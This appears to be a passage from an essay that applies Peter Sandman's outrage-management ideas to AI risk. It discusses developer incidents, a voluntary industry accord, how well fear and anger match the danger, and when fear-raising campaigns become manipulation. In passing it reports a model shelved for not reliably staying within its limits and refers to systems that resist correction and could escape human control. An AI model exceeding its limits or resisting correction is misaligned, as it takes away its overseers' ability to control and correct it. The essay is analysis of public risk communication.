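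At the Sydney hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said of breaches like the Medicare one, "We haven't found anything like this and we have looked." This wording is careful by Sandman's standards because Orr describes the search without promising that nothing will turn up.

According to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, OpenAI publicly discussed what it called the "wiki incident" only after Reuters had published a story about it. The company then said that it needed to expand its disclosure practices and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting unintended behaviour by AI. Both statements were reasonable, but people give companies little credit for candour that follows a news report.

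### Who gets some control

In *Managing Justified Outrage*, Sandman describes a gold company that thought environmental groups could block its proposed mine. He suggested that the company give the groups an enforceable veto. The groups then felt safe enough to negotiate, and they eventually accepted the mine in return for a contract that let them enforce the permit conditions themselves.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence gives outsiders much less. President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed it on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press (2026) reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The external auditor is a step towards the accountability Sandman recommends. But the accord is voluntary and nobody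 can enforce it in court, so worried citizens have to trust the companies they are worried about. Australia's proposed regulator, which would have the power to impose penalties, is closer to the gold-mine contract.

Data centres are the one AI controversy in which neighbours can sometimes veto a project, and dozens of American communities have done so. Sandman's *Managing Justified Outrage* is about this kind of project, which may be good for the world but is bad for the people next door. One of his clients wanted to build a wind farm near an affluent town and kept saying it couldn't understand how anybody could object. Sandman thought this insulted residents who already faced noise and a ruined view. The company eventually admitted that the wind farm might not be good for the neighbourhood. It also told residents that it expected to win, that beating them would cost about $8 million, and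 that it would rather spend the money on them. The residents replied that their support was worth more like $15 million, and the two sides began negotiating.

Some developers have taken a similar approach to data centres. In *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure* (2026), Microsoft promised to pay enough for electricity to keep its data centres from raising residents' bills, and not to ask for local property tax cuts. These promises address a real complaint about fairness. Sandman would add that angry people tend to see an unprompted offer as a bribe, and that compensation works better after an apology, when residents have demanded it and can take credit for winning it.

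Distrust can also spread from one dispute to another. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026) reports that the Medicare breach increased scrutiny of data-centre approvals, though these have little direct connection to a statistics portal. A developer that deals well with its neighbours may still face more scrutiny because another company sent an email late.

### Developers who warn about their own product

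On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for independent evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate how fast it advances, and for governments to cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to bringing in evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

Amodei's warning may be honest. He sees the most advanced systems before the public does, and companies rarely advertise that their product could be catastrophic. Evaluators inside Anthropic could also embarrass the company. Developers have sometimes accepted real setbacks as well. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) describes OpenAI abandoning the planned October release of a model that did not reliably stay within the limits it had been given.

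On the other reading, the warning serves the company. Calling a product dangerous also implies that it is powerful, which may attract investors and customers. Rich companies can comply with regulation more easily than small ones, and an agreement to slow down together would protect whoever is ahead. Anthropic has also become less willing to slow down alone. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that in February the company dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

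Both readings can be true of the same person, and neither settles whether the danger is real. A more useful test is what a company gives up even when its rivals don't. Embedding evaluators passes this test to some extent, depending on whether the evaluators can publish what they find or delay a release. A call for everyone to slow down doesn't pass, because it requires nothing of the company until everyone agrees. Amodei could answer that he wants coordination because a company that stops alone may simply let a less careful one take the lead. That is a serious argument, but a company with no intention of stopping would make it too.

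The similarly titled *Pacing the Frontier* was a letter from staff, who can't change a company's strategy on their own, so the question "Why don't you just stop?" has less force against them. They also risk annoying their employer. But many AI employees own shares in the companies they work for, so they have a financial interest too.

Sandman did not write about AI companies' warnings, but his model suggests that they will make people believe in the danger without making them trust the companies. An admission of danger is more credible than a claim of safety, but in his model speakers build trust by admitting their own misconduct, which a warning about the whole industry's pace does not do. Such a warning also reminds people that a few companies control the risk and that nobody asked the public. Unless it comes with some transfer of control, people will naturally ask why the person giving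 it is still building AI.

Quinnipiac reported low trust in AI leaders at the end of September, which fits this prediction but doesn't confirm it. To confirm it, pollsters would have to measure trust in the same companies before and after a warning.

### Pacifying people who are right

One objection to outrage management is that it helps powerful organisations pacify people who have a just complaint. Sandman concedes much of this, writing that calming a project's opponents can help a skilful minority win approval for something that most local people rightly but mildly oppose. He answers that activists can also rouse people to stop a project that would do more good than harm, and that this is how democracy works. His answer is less reassuring when one side is among the richest companies in the world and can pay for advice like his.

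Sandman's better reply is that the methods don't work as a trick. He holds that organisations usually can't reduce outrage much until they change themselves, and he tells them to change what they do as well as what they say. If he is right, people who calm down have usually received something in return, such as an admission, a veto or a lower electricity bill. He also denies that he can persuade people to accept what they ought to reject. They may become calmer, he says, "but they'll still be against you. And they should be."

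Changes that reduce outrage about AI need not reduce the hazard. A developer could report every incident within 48 hours, apologise in person, welcome auditors and pay its neighbours' power bills, all while building a system it could not control. People would have good reasons to like the company more, but no reason to feel safer. If Sandman is right that hazard and outrage are barely correlated, this outcome is quite likely.

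In a passage from his website, reprinted in *Outrage Management*, Sandman writes that reducing outrage is socially valuable only if the hazard is genuinely small. If a company proposes something so dangerous that no rational person would live near it, the community needs its outrage to defend itself, and he considers it unethical for the company to try to reduce it. He also rules out compensation in such cases, such as offering to pay for a park when the project might kill people.

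When an AI developer answers a question about extinction by promising that AI will cure diseases and make everyone richer, the promise can resemble offering a park to people worried about a local hazard. The comparison is a little unfair, because a cure saves lives and a park doesn't. But a cure would make the bargain acceptable only if people knew how large the risk was and had some say in whether to take it.

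A developer's task therefore depends on the hazard estimate, which is disputed. A developer that sincerely thinks catastrophe is extremely unlikely can try to calm people in good faith, though it may be wrong. One that has publicly warned of catastrophe can't, because it has already said the hazard is high. It may apologise for conduct that angers people, such as sending an email late, but by Sandman's rule it should work on the danger and not try to reduce people's fear of losing control of AI. Sandman's example is a mine whose waste dam could collapse at any moment and bury the neighbourhood below. The company has to start fixing the dam before it tries to change how the neighbours feel.

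## What it would mean for outrage to match the hazard

In Sandman's model, risk communicators encourage outrage when a hazard is high and reduce it when the hazard is low. This makes sense only if some amount of outrage is right for a hazard of a given size. Both people who think the public is too calm about advanced AI and people who think the public is hysterical rely on that assumption.

### Three standards of calibration

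A response is calibrated when its strength matches the size of the risk, given the evidence. This can mean at least three things. Proportionality requires the strength of people's feelings to scale with expected harm, so that ten times the expected deaths cause ten times the fear. Ranking requires only that people fear larger risks more than smaller ones. Responsiveness requires their feelings to change when the evidence changes, however strong those feelings were at first.

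Suppose that risks A, B and C cause 1,000, 100 and 10 expected deaths a year, and that three people rate their fear of each from 0 to 100. New research then halves the estimate for A, to 500.

| Person | Fear of A, B and C | Fear of A after the new research | Proportional at first? | Right ranking? | Responsive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 100, 10, 1 | 100 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ben | 30, 20, 10 | 25 | No | Yes | Yes |
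| Carla | 10, 40, 20 | 5 | No | No | Yes |

Anyone whose fears are proportional to the risks also ranks the risks correctly, but a person can rank them correctly without having proportional fears, as Ben does. Carla halves her fear exactly when the risk halves, yet at the start she fears the smallest risk twice as much as the largest.

Sandman's correlation of 0.2 between deaths and public upset is evidence about whether hazards that kill more people also upset the public more. It can't show whether people would change their minds if the evidence changed. So the claim that the public is badly calibrated about AI is incomplete unless the person making it specifies which standard the public fails to meet.

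### Why fear can't keep up with catastrophe

Proportionality is the most demanding standard, and for catastrophes nobody could meet it. Suppose a woman's fear of certain human extinction is 100, the most she can feel. In a world of 8 billion people, a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, so her fear of it should be 1. Her fear about the 1.19 million people who die on the roads each year should be about 0.015. Her fear for one stranger in mortal danger should be about 0.00000001, so she would feel almost nothing as she watched a child drown. If she instead rates her fear for the drowning child at 1, her fear of a 1% chance of extinction should be 80 million, and nobody can be 80 million times as frightened.

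People's feelings also respond weakly to probability. *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) describes an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people what they would pay to avoid a bad outcome. For a $20 penalty, the median answer was $1 when the chance was 1% and $18 when it was 99%. For a short, painful electric shock, the median answers were $7 and $10, an increase of only about 43% for a shock that was 99 times as likely.

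Sunstein's own experiment was less conclusive. He asked 83 law students what they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. When he described the cancer plainly, a tenfold increase in the risk raised the average answer from about $71 to $194. When he described it gruesomely, the answer rose from $133 to $241. The percentage increase was more than twice as large for the plain description, as he had predicted, but the difference was not statistically significant. The dollar increases were close, at about $123 and $108, so the gruesome wording may have raised the answers without making the students less attentive to the odds.

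A change in probability can affect people's decisions without affecting how they feel. In another study that Sunstein cites, people took account of the odds when they priced risky investments, but their reported worry hardly changed. Someone who learns that an AI catastrophe is ten times less likely than she thought might therefore cut what she would spend to prevent it and remain just as frightened. Asking her to match her decisions to the hazard is more realistic than asking her to match her fear to it.

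Ranking and responsiveness are easier to achieve. Suppose fear grew with the logarithm of expected deaths, so that every tenfold increase in deaths added the same amount of fear. If the chance of extinction fell from 1% to 0.1%, expected deaths would fall from 80 million to 8 million, but fear would fall by only about an eighth. A person whose fear worked this way would rank every risk correctly and respond to all new evidence, although an observer might not notice the change.

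### What fear fits a 1% chance of extinction?

The philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson call an emotion fitting when its object has the features that the emotion presents it as having, as fear fits danger. As Olson (2023) explains in a review of their book *Rational Sentimentalism*, they call something fearsome only if fear is a fitting response to it, not just because it frightens people. Many people are terrified of flying even though they know that a car crash is more likely than a plane crash, so their terror is real but doesn't fit.

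D'Arms and Jacobson call it the moralistic fallacy to conclude that an emotion doesn't fit its object because it would be wrong to feel it. A racist joke can be funny even though there are moral reasons not to be amused. People make a similar mistake when they decide whether fear fits by asking whether it is useful. A campaigner might argue that frightened voters would demand good laws, and a critic might argue that fear makes people miserable, but neither argument shows how dangerous AI is.

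A fitting fear must also be about the right strength, which is much harder to judge. Someone who believes there is a 1% chance of extinction and feels nothing seems to be missing something, because that is also a 1% chance that she and everyone she loves will die. Someone who is as terrified as if extinction were certain is ignoring the 99% chance that it won't happen. Many strengths of fear between these extremes seem acceptable, and no fact about AI shows that one of them is correct.

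It is easier to say which of two dangers merits more fear than to say how much fear either one merits. A 1% chance of extinction merits more fear than a 0.1% chance of it, and more than a 1% chance of a disaster that kills a thousand people. Fear of a catastrophe is therefore probably fitting if it avoids the extremes, is stronger for dangers that are more likely or more severe, and changes with the evidence. Olson complains that D'Arms and Jacobson don't make clear what fittingness is or how anyone could know what is fitting. That complaint is hard to answer when the question is how much fear a small probability deserves.

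### Fear fits danger, and anger fits wrongdoing

A more serious difficulty is that outrage includes anger as well as fear. As late as 1998, Sandman used his early definition of outrage as everything people mind about a risk except the death rate. Taken literally, this definition means that asking outrage to match hazard is asking everything else people mind about a risk to match its death rate.

An asteroid on course for Earth would be terrifying, but nobody would have reason to be angry with it. A company that secretly put a harmless dye in a town's water would give residents reason to be angry but not afraid.

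A single outrage score can't show this difference. Suppose the score is fear plus anger, each rated out of 10, and the residents who learn about the dye rate their fear at 1 and their anger at 7. Their total of 8 looks far too high for a harmless dye, although both feelings fit the situation. People who learn about the asteroid give the same ratings, but they fear it too little and are angry only because they wrongly blame the government for it. Their total still looks about right for a deadly hazard.

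The Carolina experiment involved both emotions. Readers of the nuclear waste story were about as angry at a cancer risk of 1 in 1,000,000 as at one of 1 in 100,000. Sunstein treats this as evidence of probability neglect. But the builders had broken the law in both versions, so readers had little reason to be less angry at the lower risk. Their mistake was to see more danger in the waste than in equally risky natural sand.

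The size of a hazard still affects anger somewhat, because exposing people to a large danger is usually worse than exposing them to a small one. This may be why readers became less angry when researchers explained how little radiation was involved. But anger requires a wrong, and the size of the danger affects how serious that wrong is.

### Whether strong emotion misleads people

Sunstein thinks strong emotion makes people neglect the odds. He uses this to challenge the popular view that ordinary people have a "rival rationality" that considers consent and fairness while experts count deaths. He accepts that consent and fairness matter, but thinks that when people worry far more than experts do about shark attacks or nuclear power, they are largely ignoring the odds.

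He makes an exception for cases where nobody can assign a probability. People may then do well to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule called maximin. The risk of losing control of AI comes close to being such a case. Someone who is equally frightened by forecasts of 0.38% and 3% may not trust either number. But maximin gives no clear advice if the worst outcome without advanced AI is also extinction, for example from a plague.

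In *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation*, Yale law professor Dan Kahan argues that the same evidence supports a more favorable view of emotion. He thinks people use emotion to perceive which attitude to a risk expresses their values. A man who opposes gun control may not change his mind when shootings increase, because he cares more about being able to defend himself than about his chance of being shot. Kahan cites a survey in which 87% of those who opposed more gun control said it would be wrong to stop law-abiding people from owning guns for self-protection even if doing so greatly reduced crime.

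Kahan and his colleagues tested the two views using nanotechnology, which about 80% of their participants had heard little or nothing about. If people substitute emotion for information, their feelings should influence them less as they learn more. Instead, feelings influenced risk judgements more among participants who already knew something about nanotechnology, and among those who received information during the study. Kahan says the result is not conclusive. It could also mean that people interpret new facts to suit feelings they already have.

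His account works better for guns than for electric shocks. People would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a shock and only $10 to avoid a nearly certain one, and it is hard to see what values that expresses. An emotion that expresses a reasonable value can also accompany a false belief. Someone may hate the idea that a few companies will decide humanity's future. That is a reason to object to how those companies develop AI, but it is not evidence that their systems will escape control.

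Kahan thinks emotions can be criticized. He suggests that patients who fear catching HIV from a surgeon, but calmly accept larger surgical risks, may be expressing a worldview that condemns people they consider deviant. He says officials should dispute the values behind an emotion instead of treating the emotion as a malfunction. Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, add that a commitment to democracy rules out simply dismissing the public's perceptions as failures of reasoning.

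The philosopher Sabine Roeser goes further in *Moral Emotions as Guide to Acceptable Risk* and treats emotions as a source of moral knowledge. She thinks feelings such as sympathy and fear help people notice injustice or coercion that a cost-benefit analysis leaves out. Part of her evidence comes from the neuropsychologist Antonio Damasio, whose patients had lost the capacity for emotion through brain damage. They did as well as before on IQ tests and still knew in the abstract that stealing was wrong, but they couldn't make moral judgements in real situations and took reckless risks in a gambling task.

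Damasio's patients are good evidence that people need emotion to judge risks well, but they don't show that any particular fear is accurate. Roeser accepts that emotions can mislead, and she is especially wary of fear and disgust, which can draw attention to a real moral problem but can also come from a phobia or a stereotype.

Roeser also argues that risks with the same expected harm are not always equally acceptable. People can learn from steady harms such as road deaths and reduce them, but they may be unable to stop a nuclear meltdown once it has begun. Extinction would be worse in this respect, because nobody would be left to learn from it. If Roeser is right, an AI catastrophe may merit more fear than its expected deaths alone would suggest.

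In an essay for The Philosophers' Magazine, Roeser criticises officials who ignore the public's emotions, but also those who give in to them without discussion. Her example of giving in is Germany's decision to end its nuclear energy programme after the 2011 Fukushima accident. She wants the public and experts to discuss the concerns behind their emotions. With AI, that would mean asking a frightened person what she thinks is dangerous and an angry person who she thinks has done wrong.

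### Anger that does no good

People who tell campaigners to calm down often say that anger will only hurt their cause. Srinivasan (2018), in *The Aptness of Anger*, replies that this doesn't show the anger is mistaken. She imagines an unfaithful lover who tells his partner not to be angry because it will just make him cheat more. He may be right about the consequences, but his warning gives her another reason to be angry.

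In Srinivasan's view, anger is apt only if somebody has committed a genuine moral violation. The angry person must also know about it, be angry because of it, and be no angrier than it merits. Someone who reasonably but mistakenly believes there was a violation has an excuse for her anger, but the anger still isn't apt.

Srinivasan compares apt anger to the appreciation of beauty, which has value beyond simply knowing that a thing is beautiful. A person who recognised every injustice and always acted well, but felt nothing, would be missing something. Victims of injustice often have to choose between apt anger and improving their situation, and Srinivasan considers having to make this choice a further injustice. In *Aptness Isn’t Enough*, Paytas (2022) accepts that anger has some justification when it accurately appraises wrongdoing, but argues that people should give it up anyway.

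In *Haters gonna hate*, Bertram (2019) finds Srinivasan persuasive but points out that her account depends on a separate theory of what is morally wrong. This makes her account hard to apply to AI, because people disagree about whether a company wrongs the public by building a risky technology without its consent.

*Oppositional Anger* (Fakhoury, 2021) rejects Srinivasan's requirement that a person's own reason for anger match the fact that justifies it. Suppose a woman is furious with an AI company because of a false rumour that it poisoned a river, when the company has in fact hidden a serious security breach. In Srinivasan's view, her anger isn't apt, because she is angry about something that never happened. Without the matching requirement, her anger could count as apt even though she is wrong about the reason.

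Srinivasan also objects to people who explain anger away by its causes, such as the misogynist who says a woman is angry only because she is shrill. People can make a milder form of this mistake with Sandman's outrage factors. A developer who learns that people dislike risks they didn't choose may think this explains the public's anger and never ask whether the public is right. Sandman's advice to admit misconduct is a partial safeguard, because a company can't follow it without asking what it has done wrong.

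### What fear of AI and anger at developers would need

Fear of losing control of AI is warranted only if the evidence supports a real chance that it will happen, whether or not anyone has done anything wrong. The fear should weaken if researchers find reliable ways to correct systems that resist correction, and strengthen if incidents like those of 2026 become harder to contain.

This fear fits only if the danger is real, which nobody can yet establish. For now, people can judge only whether the evidence supports the fear. The AI specialists' estimate of 3% and the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% would both justify some fear. The eightfold difference matters a great deal for how much governments should spend on prevention, but it would be hard to detect in how afraid people feel.

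Anger at a developer is warranted only if the developer has done something wrong, such as hiding evidence of danger, breaking a safety promise or carelessly exposing people to a serious risk. OpenAI's delay in telling Australia about the Medicare breach could warrant some anger even though the breach did little direct harm, and even if loss of control turned out to be impossible.

A large hazard doesn't by itself justify anger. Suppose a developer got the public's consent, published its evidence and took every precaution that outside experts recommended, but its system became dangerous for reasons nobody could have foreseen. People would have good reason to fear the system but little reason to be angry with the developer.

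A developer's beliefs also matter more to anger than to fear. Two companies might build equally dangerous systems, one believing its system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the other sincerely believing, after careful study, that the chance is near zero. The first company merits more anger because it is knowingly risking other people's lives, even though the two systems merit equal fear.

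The first company might reply that if it stopped, a less careful rival would take the lead. If that is true, and the company has done all it can to get everyone to stop together, some of the anger should be directed at its rivals and at governments that could have restrained them all. If the reply is only an excuse, the anger at the company is warranted even if its system later turns out to be safe.

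## When deliberately raising outrage is manipulation

The evidence of danger can warrant a person's fear of AI even if a campaigner used dishonest methods to frighten her. Whether he manipulated her depends on his methods.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists ten tactics that Irving could use to change Tonya's plans after failing to persuade her with reasons. One is to focus her attention on something she fears about her plan and heighten that fear until she gives the plan up. Precaution advocacy can look much the same, since Sandman says it aims to arouse "some healthy outrage" so that people take precautions or demand them.

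Most philosophers distinguish manipulation from both coercion and rational persuasion. They disagree about what it is, and therefore about which frightening messages count.

### Four accounts of manipulation

Sunstein counts an influence as manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. Subliminal advertising would be a clear case if it worked as well as people imagine. Emotional warnings are harder to judge. A speaker who frightens an audience probably engages their judgement enough by then presenting the evidence and taking questions, but may not if a petition goes round immediately. "Sufficiently" is vague, though, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that graphic pictures of what smoking does aren't obviously manipulative, even when they tell smokers nothing new.

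The philosopher Robert Noggle argued in a 1996 paper that manipulators try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. Beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters to the choice. A frightening warning is therefore acceptable if the danger merits the fear, but manipulative if the speaker tries to cause more fear than he thinks the danger merits.

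Noggle judges the speaker by the speaker's own view of which mental states are faulty, so Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, calls his account influencer-centred. Jason Hanna argues that the mental state must be objectively faulty. Suppose a campaigner who is certain that AI will kill everyone terrifies an audience. If AI is in fact harmless, he has manipulated them by Hanna's standard but not by Noggle's.

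Anne Barnhill's definition also requires a person to fall short of such ideals, but in a way that typically isn't, or probably isn't, in her own interest. Exaggerated fear that leads a smoker to quit might therefore not count as manipulation. Joel Rudinow instead counts deception or playing on a person's supposed weakness as manipulation. Both accounts are awkward to apply to AI warnings. Signing a petition takes almost no effort and any benefit goes to everybody, so it hardly affects the signer's own interest. It is also strange to call a parent's fear for a child a weakness, though a campaigner can certainly exploit it.

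Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as influencing people in a way they aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. On this covert-influence account, a campaigner who shows a terrifying film isn't manipulating people if he says beforehand that he hopes it will frighten them. The account handles subtle tricks well, but it misses nagging and guilt trips, which are easy to notice. Some philosophers reply that only the manipulator's intention must be hidden, but a teenager nagging for a phone doesn't hide that either.

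### The right fear for the wrong reason

The accounts disagree most sharply when a bad method produces a warranted feeling. Suppose a woman has never thought about losing control of AI, and a campaigner shows her a film in which a red-eyed robot hunts a family through a house. She comes out exactly as frightened of advanced AI as the evidence warrants, but because of the robot.

By Sunstein's standard, the campaigner manipulated the woman, because the film gave her nothing to reflect on. By Noggle's standard, he didn't manipulate her as long as he thought that much fear was appropriate. He didn't by Barnhill's standard either, because her fear doesn't fall short of any ideal for emotions. On the covert account, whether he manipulated her depends on whether she could easily have noticed how the film was affecting her. Massimo Renzo thinks people can manipulate someone into doing what she has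 reason to do, if they get her to do it for the wrong reason.

Renzo's answer is the most convincing here, because being afraid for the wrong reason has consequences later. The woman's fear is the right size only by luck. If researchers found a reliable way to keep AI systems under human control, her fear ought to fall, but the robot would be just as frightening.

People can still have good reasons other than safety for taking a precaution. Sandman says people began wearing seatbelts more to avoid a ticket than to avoid being killed, and even more to set a good example for their children. A ticket is a real cost and a child's education is a real benefit, so these drivers acted for good reasons, though not the ones safety experts cared about most. Renzo's account rules out giving people a reason that isn't a good one.

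### Sandman's defence of his own work

In his 2016 email, Sandman writes that he earns his living helping clients "manipulate" outrage up or down (the quotation marks are his). He denies that this is necessarily wrong, since clients' goals may be selfish or altruistic and their methods candid or devious. But he tells readers that they can't trust his assurances and should judge for themselves. He disagrees with the view that only neutral information is ethical, but calls it "a defensible view".

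Sandman says clients facing an unlikely catastrophe usually want to describe it without unduly frightening people, but he admits that they sometimes want to describe it "without *duly* frightening them". By Noggle's definition, a client who wants people calmer than the facts warrant is asking for help with manipulation.

The neutral-information view is hard to put into practice because speakers often can't avoid influencing people. A surgeon can say that 90% of patients survive an operation or that 10% die, and some evidence suggests that more patients choose surgery when they hear the survival rate. If she gives both figures, she still has to put one first. But the difficulty of avoiding influence doesn't by itself justify choosing whichever version works best.

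A campaigner can't avoid affecting people's feelings, but he is still responsible for how he deliberately affects them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a useful analogy. A man travelling to a job interview on a packed subway train can't help bumping into other passengers, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just before it closes.

### Communicative accuracy

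Sandman sets a limit on what communicators may leave out. In 1958 the mathematician Warren Weaver proposed in *Science* that a simplified statement has "communicative accuracy" if it brings its audience closer to a correct understanding and its inaccuracies do not block further progress towards the truth.

Sandman (2012), in *Misoversimplification*, turns the second condition into a practical rule that speakers must often include the facts they most want to omit. Suppose nine studies find that a chemical doesn't cause leukaemia and one finds that it does. A speaker who thinks the chemical is safe may describe only two or three of the nine, but must mention the tenth. Otherwise the audience will believe that all the research agrees, and when they later hear about the omitted study, they will have to reject it or stop trusting the speaker.

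The rule applies even if the speaker is right. After the United States found its first case of mad cow disease in 2003, the Department of Agriculture correctly believed that the threat to people was small. It feared that the plain facts would make the threat seem larger, so it presented them misleadingly. Sandman and Lanard called this "misleading toward the truth". Sandman objects to it partly because people who discover the deception stop believing the truth as well, and partly because it treats the public as objects to steer.

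Speakers can break the rule without saying anything false. *Misleading Health Consumers Through Violations of Communicative Norms*, published in *Psychological Science*, uses the word "paltering" for true statements that lead people to false conclusions. One of Sandman's examples is a television advertisement that said up to 80% of infants with whooping cough catch it from family members, and added "when a source was identified" in small print. The study behind the figure identified no source for 22% to 52% of infants. If relatives accounted for 80% of the known sources, they were the confirmed source in only about 39% to 62% of all cases.

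Sandman considers that advertisement fairly benign, because it warned people about a serious risk and hardly anyone disputed the advice. He thinks the World Health Organization did worse when it stated that bird flu killed about 60% of the people it infected. The figure covered only laboratory-confirmed cases, which tended to be severe, and experts were arguing about it at the time. He thinks the worst of the three was a training manual that told polio vaccinators to assure parents that the oral vaccine had no side effects, when in rare cases it causes polio.

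Sandman considers false reassurance worse than exaggerated warning because a smoke alarm that goes off without a fire is a nuisance, while one that stays silent during a fire is a disaster. The comparison is a good argument for warning people about improbable dangers, but a poor one for exaggerating them. People know that burnt toast can set off a smoke alarm, and they can check the kitchen. People who hear that AI will probably kill them have no comparable way to check whether the warning is true.

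In *Educational Falsehoods*, the philosopher Lepoutre opposes what he describes as a near-consensus that experts must be honest, and defends some falsehoods that experts tell to build public support for responsible policy. He limits the defence to non-ideal circumstances in which the falsehood helps people understand. Even if he is right, his defence would be hard to apply to falsehoods about AI extinction, because the experts disagree about what the public ought to understand.

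### The e-cigarette dispute

Sandman's strongest accusation of dishonesty is against people on his own side of public health. In April 2015 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a survey of teenage tobacco use. Between 2011 and 2014 the share of high-school students who had used an e-cigarette in the previous month rose from 1.5% to 13.4%, while the share who had smoked an ordinary cigarette fell from 15.8% to 9.2%.

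The agency announced in the headline of its news release that e-cigarette use had tripled in a year and that overall tobacco use had not declined. It did not mention the fall in cigarette smoking until a clause in the fourth paragraph, and never gave the size of the fall. In *A Promising Candidate for Most Dangerously Dishonest Public Health News Release*, Sandman (2015) complained that the agency had treated vaping and smoking as equivalent, although smoke causes most of the harm from cigarettes. He feared that teenagers who believed the two were equivalent would think they "might as well smoke".

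Sandman admits that the survey couldn't show whether vaping was replacing smoking or would lead to more of it. His charge of omission doesn't depend on the answer, because even if vaping led to smoking, parents reading about teenagers and nicotine would want to know that cigarette use had dropped by two-fifths.

The case also changed his mind somewhat. In 2010 he had written that dishonesty, "or at least exaggeration", was more acceptable in a warning than in a reassurance. Lanard had long thought him too tolerant, and by 2015 he partly agreed with her. He still had two particular reasons for judging the CDC harshly. People expect activists to exaggerate, but they need to be able to believe the CDC when it says a vaccine is safe. And exaggerating a small risk does harm when it drives people towards a larger one.

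The dispute resumed in 2019, when Americans who vaped began to develop serious lung injuries. The evidence pointed mainly to black-market cannabis cartridges. A BMJ blog post notes that the CDC's website advised people worried about the illness to "consider refraining" from vaping, but its statements to the media told people not to vape. According to the Reason Foundation's *Congress must hold CDC accountable for its vaping missteps*, the agency dropped its blanket advice in January 2020, but most of the public kept blaming e-cigarettes. The foundation is a libertarian think tank that campaigns against restrictions on vaping. Glantz's *E-cig advocates criticize CDC for promoting health misinformation with their own misinformation* (2022) defends the agency against a later group of critics.

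In *Dishonest E-Cig Warnings and the Ethics of Health Scares*, written as two emails to Faye Flam, Sandman (2019) explains when officials may use a frightening but rare event to draw attention to something else. He says they should first ask whether the cases are the tip of an iceberg, as the earliest AIDS cases were, or a medical curiosity. If they can't tell, they should take the cases seriously. If the number is almost certain to stay small, he considers it "a moral imperative" to say so.

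Sandman thinks officials may use the public's attention if they do so honestly. When an outbreak is tiny and likely to stay tiny, he suggests saying so, then naming the bigger dangers of the behaviour behind it. He would let officials raise gun control after a school shooting, provided they don't imply that mass shootings cause most gun deaths. That false impression matters because the measures that might prevent a massacre differ from those that would prevent most shootings.

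### Five messages about AI

Campaigners who warn about AI face the same choices. The table gives editorial judgements of five kinds of message, based on whether their claims are true, what they leave out, how they influence the listener, and whether the speaker could openly explain the method.

| Message | Truth | Omission | Route | Transparency | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A vivid, accurate scenario in which people lose control of AI | Sound, if the speaker calls it one possibility | None, if the speaker says how likely it is | Imagination draws attention to a relevant danger | Open | Acceptable |
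| "There's a 5% chance that AI will wipe us out" | A real survey figure, misdescribed | That it is a guess, and that others guess far lower | A guess borrows the authority of a measurement | The number's origin is hidden | Misleading, and manipulative if deliberate |
| A rare chatbot-related suicide presented as typical | The death is real, but the claim that it is typical is false | How rare such deaths are | People mistake a memorable case for a common one | Explaining the method would spoil it | Manipulative |
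| Opponents of a data centre recruited to support a law on loss of control | Can be entirely true | Often the campaigner's main aim | Anger about one issue carries over to another | Depends on whether the campaigner states the aim | Acceptable if the aim is open and the shared reason is real |
| "It would be awful, but look how unlikely it is", said to alarm people | True | None | The listener resists the speaker's emphasis | The intention is hidden | Borderline |

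The scenario passes most easily, but detail can mislead. If a story has five steps, and each has a 60% chance of following from the one before, the chance of the whole story is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. A listener who finds each step plausible may well think the ending probable. Speakers should therefore give a probability for the whole story, or admit that they can't.

Quoting the 5% on its own is like quoting the 60% death rate for bird flu. It leaves out that the researchers' question also covered permanent disempowerment and that superforecasters gave a far lower estimate. Even if a campaigner believes the 5% himself, he is passing on a faulty belief, because he conveys far more confidence than the evidence supports.

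A speaker can do this by accident. The Global Priorities Project may have done so with the Stern Review's 0.1%, though Sandman reports that the group and its critic disagreed about whether anyone had a motive. Such carelessness misleads people without manipulating them, at least until the speaker keeps using the number after someone has pointed out the mistake.

### A rare death as evidence of a common danger

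Campaigners have published a rationale for something close to the third message. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that vivid stories of present-day harm help make AI a political issue "regardless of how common they may be". They explain this with the availability heuristic, people's habit of judging how often something happens by how easily they can recall an example. Their example is Adam Raine, a teenager whose suicide led to a lawsuit over a chatbot's role. They acknowledge that his death leads people to believe such outcomes are more common than they may be.

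The researchers don't tell campaigners to claim that such deaths are typical, and they have serious reasons for using the stories. The deaths are real, and the researchers think public anger about them could overcome the industry's influence and lead to rules that also help prevent catastrophes. A harm also needn't be common to deserve a law, particularly when the victims are children.

But if a campaigner expects people to overestimate how common the deaths are, and counts on that mistake to gain their support, he is using a belief he knows may be false. That is manipulation on Noggle's account and probably on Sunstein's. It also fails Sandman's standard for small clusters, unless the campaigner has reason to think there are many more deaths than the known ones. It may also hurt the campaign, because a company can respond by publishing the true rate, and people who learn that they overestimated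 one AI danger may then dismiss the others.

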